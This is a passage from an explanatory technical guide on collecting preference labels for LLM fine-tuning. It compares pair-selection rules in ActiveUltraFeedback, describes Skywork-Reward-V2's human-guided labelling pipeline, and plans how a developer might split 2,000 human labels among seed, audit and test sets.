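Routing takes the response pairs as given, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studies which pairs to create. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote a response. A reward model predicted the quality of each response, with an uncertainty estimate, and a selection rule chose two responses for labelling. The reward model then trained on the new label, so its predictions improved as the data grew.

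The table compares several rules on UltraFeedback's prompts. The middle column shows how much the mean of four benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved after DPO. The last column shows how much a separately trained reward model improved on RewardBench 2.

| Responses selected for comparison | Policy after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair whose outcome is most uncertain (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
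| Two that are probably among the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good and one probably bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, with the larger model as the winner (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Selecting uncertain pairs, a standard way to save labels, produced a worse policy than selecting pairs at random. Uncertain pairs tend to contain two responses of similar quality, and a policy learns little from them whichever response wins. With large-gap pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match their scores with the full dataset. About half of DRTS's gain comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, but its average on the other three benchmarks is more than twice that of random selection.

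All the labels came from a language model that scored each response on the UltraFeedback criteria. The experiment therefore shows which pairs are worth labeling with a model judge, and a large gap in the judge's scores may partly reflect a difference in length. The last row may be the most useful for deciding how to use human labels, because DeltaQwen used no labels and had the highest mean score after DPO. When one response is obviously better, a human label adds almost no information. The developer should leave such pairs to the model and use human labels where people might disagree with it.

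A developer could add part of this idea to SPA with little extra effort. The policy could generate four or more responses to each prompt, and the developer could pair those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The gaps between these responses would be smaller than those between responses from 30 different models, so the benefit may be smaller too.

### Using human labels as examples for the labelling model

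In *RLTHF*, human labels influence the rest of the pool only through the reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also showed human labels directly to the labelling models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. The 8-billion-parameter reward model they trained on these pairs is the one that tops *RewardBench 2*.

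In the first stage of their pipeline, people and models work through about a million pairs over eight rounds. People verify some of the pairs. For each of the others, the developers retrieve similar pairs that people have already judged and put them in the prompt as examples. Several language models then label the new pair, and the developers combine their votes.

Human labels show the labelling models how to judge and also reveal where the reward model is weak. The developers train the reward model on the model-made labels, then test it on the human-labelled pairs to decide what to label next. If it gives the human-preferred response a probability p of 0.5 or less, they look for 8 similar unverified pairs. Otherwise they look for 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.6 leads to 4 new pairs and a p of 0.9 leads to one.

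No people take part in the second stage, which covers tens of millions of pairs. The developers keep a pair's existing label if the best reward model agrees with it. Otherwise, they have the language models judge the pair again, using human-labelled examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provides another check.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline in its first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points compared with plain model labelling. Another 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model, but about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

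The most useful result for a developer with a small budget concerns how people did the labelling:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and detailed rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain can't be distinguished from zero. Most crowdworkers label data by choosing quickly between two responses, and such a label seems to be worth much less than a careful, researched one. If checking facts triples the cost of a label, buying a third as many could still be better, at least where answers can be right or wrong. Annotators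 have less to look up on matters of taste, and these benchmarks are weak evidence about the preferences of one company's users.

Examples don't always help a labelling model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they made PaLM 2 L agree with people less often. Liu and colleagues chose examples that resembled each new pair, which may explain their better result. A developer can use a few hundred held-out human labels to check whether examples help before relabelling the pool.

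### Dividing 2,000 human labels

Suppose the developer in the running case hasn't yet bought the seed and can afford 2,000 human labels, which would cost $1,340 from crowdworkers. Spending them all on the seed would leave no way to tell whether the synthetic labels are any good or whether the final policy is better. A reasonable division is:

| Use | Labels | Pairs that people see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
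| Seed | 1,400 | Two responses from the starting model to prompts drawn at random from the pool | Before the first round |
| Audit sample | 200, then 100 and 100 | A random draw from the pairs that the policy has just labelled | In each of the three rounds, before training |
| Test set | 200 | The final policy's answer and a baseline's, on reserved prompts | Once, after the last round |

The seed gets the largest share because a policy trained on too few human labels can't rank its own responses. In Kim and colleagues' tests, DPO began to help between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, so choosing 1,400 for the seed is a judgement. A linear probe's accuracy rose only slowly beyond 500 labels, so a developer using one could move several hundred labels from the seed to the other uses.

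Having the starting model write the seed's responses removes most of the mismatch introduced by the UltraFeedback seed. Drawing the prompts at random keeps the seed representative of the pool. The developer can hold out 200 of the seed's pairs to compare labelling methods, then return them to the training set before the first round.

The first audit is the largest because it informs the most consequential decision, whether to train on synthetic labels at all. The later audits have margins of error of about 8.5 points, compared with 6 for the first, so they can detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline.

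Once the developer has recorded the agreement rate, the audited pairs can join the seed for training. They are especially useful there because they record people's preferences between responses that the current policy writes. By the end, 1,800 of the 2,000 labels have helped train the policy. If the errors in an audit are concentrated in one topic, the developer can use the next hundred labels on that topic, but that round then has no random audit.

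The 200 test labels are not used for training or tuning. They can't be collected until the final policy exists, because people need to judge its answers. The baseline should be a policy trained with DPO on only the other 1,800 human labels. Comparing the final policy with the starting model instead would credit the synthetic labels with improvements that came from the human labels.

With 200 human comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the test's margin of error is 6.9 points. The prediction-powered correction is most useful here because both policies are fixed, so no further training can exploit it. If the developer reserves 2,000 prompts, has a judge model unrelated to the policy compare the answers on all of them, and has people compare a random 200, the tuned correction lowers the margin to about 6.1 points at 75% agreement between the judge and people, or about 4.5 at 90%. A developer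 who expects a gain of only 3 or 4 points should put more human labels into the test, because with 200 it could easily miss a gain that small.
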